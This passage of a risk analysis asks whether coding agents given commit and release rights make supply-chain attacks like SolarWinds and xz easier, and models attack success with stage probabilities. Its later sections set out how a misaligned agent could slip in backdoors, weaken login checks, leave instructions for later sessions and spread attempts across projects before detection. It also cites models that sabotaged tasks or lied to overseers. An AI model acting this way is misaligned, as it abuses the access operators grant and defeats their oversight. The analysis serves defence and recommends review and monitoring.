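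The 39% for SolarWinds is an upper limit. SolarWinds found that the attackers had used stolen credentials to study its development environment and email for at least nine months before their first test. They may therefore have had much of the access they needed early on, and spent the remaining months learning how the company built Orion.

The share also depends on how far back the records go. The first timeline that Krebs on Security (2021) reported dates the start of the break-in to September 2019. Counting from then, the attackers took about one month out of 15, or 7%, to reach the test. Neither count includes any work the attackers did before they left their first trace.

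### Estimates of cost

Elapsed time is a poor measure of effort, because an attacker can spend months mostly waiting. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, estimated cost more directly. They asked ten of Google's offensive security experts how many working days a Google specialist of average skill would need to repeat 13 major attacks, including SolarWinds and NotPetya, without AI tools. They then converted the days to money.

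The study did not examine which costs commit and release rights would remove, so the last column of the table is only a rough judgement.

| Phase | Average share of cost | Would an agent with these rights avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Building the malicious code and any exploit | 35.9% | Only the exploit |
| Studying the target | 19.2% | Partly |
| Acting on the attack's objective | 17.6% | No |
| Exploiting a flaw | 9.8% | Mostly |
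| Delivering the code | 8.3% | Mostly |
| Communicating with infected systems | 6.4% | No |
| Installing the code | 3.2% | Mostly |

An agent would mostly avoid phases that make up about 21% of the cost, or 41% if it also didn't need to study the target. The saving could be much larger in attacks where finding a new flaw took up most of the first phase. These shares are only a rough guide, because most of the 13 cases were not supply-chain attacks and all the experts worked for one company.

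SolarWinds was an outlier that raised the average estimated cost of acting on the objective, meaning using the access once gained, from $16,500 to $525,000. It also raised the phase's average share of an attack's cost from 11.0% to 17.6%. If these averages cover only the five cases where the phase was a major cost, it would have made up about 44% of the experts' estimated cost of the SolarWinds attack. If they cover all 13 cases, it would have made up about 97%.

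### What an agent with these rights can skip

The best argument that granted rights matter is that an agent can start with the rights Jia Tan had after 505 days. It doesn't have to persuade anyone to trust it, because the operator has already decided to. With write access and no required review, Mythos 5 could have merged the code that a maintainer refused in AISI's July tests.

A team that receives dozens of pull requests a day from its agents also has little reason to find another one strange. Jha and colleagues treat a human insider as a particularly serious threat in AI-assisted development, because someone with the right access can approve a malicious change "with minimal scrutiny". An agent that can approve changes through a person's account has the same opportunity.

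Finally, an agent that runs in the build job would have to hide its change but not its presence, because there is no intrusion to detect. The SolarWinds attackers had to hide their presence on the company's build system. Krebs on Security reports that their tool, SUNSPOT, kept lines of the backdoor out of the build logs and checked that its changes would not cause build errors. CrowdStrike, the security company that analysed SUNSPOT, concluded that its developers had "invested a lot of effort" in staying hidden.

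In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) base their threat model on authorised access. Their policy memo, from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, is about AI models in government agencies and contractors, not coding agents in particular. They define insider risk as the combination of authorised access and actions that can, intentionally or not, damage national security. They argue that AI models now meet both conditions, so the risk is "functionally indistinguishable" from that posed by human staff.

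One human example is Terry Childs, a network engineer for San Francisco who used his legitimate administrative access to the city's fibre-optic network to deny others control of parts of it. An agent with administrator rights over a company's cloud account could do something similar without breaking in.

Pistillo and colleagues add that AI models may pose a higher risk than people, because agencies have programmes for detecting human insiders but most of the definitions those programmes rely on cover only "a person" or "personnel". This concern is reasonable, but AI models may also pose a lower risk in some respects. An operator can record every command an agent runs and test the same model thousands of times before giving it access, which is impossible with an employee.

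The evidence that models would misuse their access is weaker than the evidence that they have it. The memo cites experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, secretly tried to gain more access or lied to their overseers. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models that behave this way in adversarial tests will not necessarily do so once deployed.

Another advantage, according to Vyskočil and colleagues, is that a malicious coding tool could slip harmful code into a project without the user knowing and, because it also runs code, execute it almost immediately. Several stages of the attack would then happen at once on the developer's own machine.

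### The work that remains

The main objection is that access is often easy to get already. The attackers behind wfx-loot had nearly 5,000 compromised accounts, so the rights granted to an agent would have given them little more.

Getting into SolarWinds may also have taken little effort. The company's investigators could not establish how the attackers got in, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later sued SolarWinds for allegedly misleading investors. According to CRN's *SEC*, the agency alleged that in January 2019 the attackers used a device not managed by the company to connect through its VPN, the system that lets staff reach the internal network from outside. TechTarget quotes the SEC's caveat that they may have got in earlier by other means.

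The SEC's *Amended Complaint* (2024) also describes an engineer's August 2018 warning that anyone with standard login details could connect from any device. If the SEC's allegations are right, the attackers needed only an ordinary login to enter the network, then took another 14 months to release the backdoor. An agent in the build job could have skipped some of those months, but would still have had to design a backdoor that nobody would notice.

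Stolen logins are cheap, but most lead to repositories that little other software depends on, and an attacker who wants one widely used library can't count on finding its maintainer's login among them. Jia Tan's long effort to get into xz suggests that they had no easier way in, or thought that Collin would notice a stolen login too quickly.

Distribution and concealment can also take a lot of work after the release. Within ten days of the first backdoored version of xz, users of Red Hat's distributions were seeing memory errors caused by the backdoor. According to the timeline, Jia Tan published a false explanation for them on 8 March 2024, then replaced the backdoor files and released a new version the next day. Jia Tan had also been emailing a Fedora developer to get the new version included, and Hans Jansen returned to ask Debian for an update, but Freund found the backdoor despite these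 efforts.

Using the access gained through a compromised release can require a separate operation. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the SolarWinds attackers acquired most of the internet infrastructure it observed them using between December 2019 and March 2020, and had registered at least one domain as early as August 2019. They also installed further malware on the networks they most wanted to search. An agent's right to release software doesn't give it servers for controlling infected machines or a way to sort through thousands of victims.

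AI may also make it easier for outsiders to gain rights. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* and found that AI tended to help most with three tactics, including getting into the target's systems. The effect varied a lot between attacks. But if outsiders can break in more easily, the rights granted to an agent give it less of an advantage over them.

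These objections are strongest for espionage and weakest for destruction. An attacker who wants to read a government's email for months has to stay hidden and manage the access, while one who just wants to delete data only has to keep the harmful release unnoticed until enough people have installed it.

### A small model of success

Murray and colleagues also provide a method for combining these points. They divide an attack into steps, give each step a probability of success, and combine these probabilities with the number of attackers, how often each one tries and the damage a success would cause. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), sets out the general approach. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers because their estimates are so uncertain.

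A much simpler version multiplies the probabilities of the six stages:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Here p₁ is the chance of gaining the rights, and each later probability is conditional on success in the earlier stages. Granting the rights raises p₁ to 1, which multiplies the overall chance of success by 1 over the original p₁ if the other probabilities stay the same.

The numbers below are invented to show how the model works. The first two rows assume a 90% chance of inserting the change, 50% of passing review and build, 80% of distributing it, 30% of staying undetected long enough and 50% of using the access. Their product is 5.4%.

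| Attack | Chance of gaining rights | Chance of success | Chance if rights are granted | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying through a popular package, after earning trust | 5% | 0.27% | 5.4% | 20 times |
| The same attack with a stolen login that probably works | 80% | 4.3% | 5.4% | 1.25 times |
| Spying through a little-used package, after earning trust | 5% | 0.003% | 0.07% | 20 times |
| Deleting data through a popular package, after earning trust | 5% | 1.6% | 32% | 20 times |

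Commit and release rights make a large difference to an outsider who has to earn trust, but very little to a thief who probably already has a working login. People who disagree about how much access matters may therefore be comparing an agent with different attackers.

The third row is for a little-used package with an assumed chance of only 1% of reaching any system worth spying on. Success is still 20 times as likely with granted rights, but the chance remains below one in a thousand. In the last row, the harmful code needs to stay hidden only until users install it (90%) and then works by itself (100%). Granting the rights adds about 31 percentage points to the chance of success in that row, compared with about five for spying through the same package.

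An operator can also grant the agent rights but make a later stage of the attack harder. Suppose the agent can write to the repository, but requiring a separate person to review every change cuts the chance of passing review and build from 50% to 10%. The agent's chance of successful spying then falls from 5.4% to about 1.1%. That is still four times the outsider's chance, but review has removed most of the agent's advantage. If reviewers approve changes by habit, the chance of passing review and build stays close to 50% and the advantage remains.

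The product gives the chance of success for only one attempt. A thief with a 4.3% chance per project who tried 50 similar projects would have about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. An agent assigned to one project would have one attempt, with a 5.4% chance of success. The number of attempts can therefore matter more than granted rights, and it may be harder to estimate. Estimates from Murray and colleagues' panel of nine security experts varied far more on how much AI would increase quantities, such as the number of attackers, than on its effect on probabilities.

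### What changes for a misaligned AI

For human attackers, the model starts with someone who has already decided to attack. For an AI, it must also include the probability that the AI tries to attack. If that probability is one in a million per task, even complete access to a popular package adds little risk from any single task. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that probability for ordinary coding work.

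A misaligned agent doesn't need to buy a login or spend years earning trust to get commit and release rights, but it usually can't choose which project it works on. It is almost certain to have these rights on its assigned project and much less likely to have them on any other, unless it finds a credential. Operators can limit the risk by giving agents release rights on as few widely used projects as possible.

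Short sessions are another obstacle. The xz attack required related changes over many months, while a coding agent may work for a few hours and start the next task with no memory of the last. It could leave instructions for later sessions, as agents did in AISI's July tests, but someone might find them. It could also finish in one session by making a single subtle change, such as weakening a login check. Exploiting that weakness would still require a later session with access to the affected systems, or an outsider who knew about it.

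Monitoring affects a misaligned agent more than it affects most attackers, because the operator can see the agent's commands, and often its reasoning, from the start. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing a model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it continuously and blocking attempts at misuse. They also want control measures that prevent harm even if a model gets past the tests and the monitoring. A narrow release right is one such measure, because it lowers the first probability in the stage model.

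The same misaligned model could also work on thousands of widely used projects at once and make thousands of attempts, each with the 5.4% chance of success from the example. But the attempts would not be independent, because one discovery could lead operators to withdraw the model everywhere. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that someone recognises any given failed attempt as an attack, and that this ends all further attempts. The model would then have about a 22% chance of succeeding at least once, however many projects it works on. If operators recognised only one failed attempt in a hundred, the chance would be about 85%.
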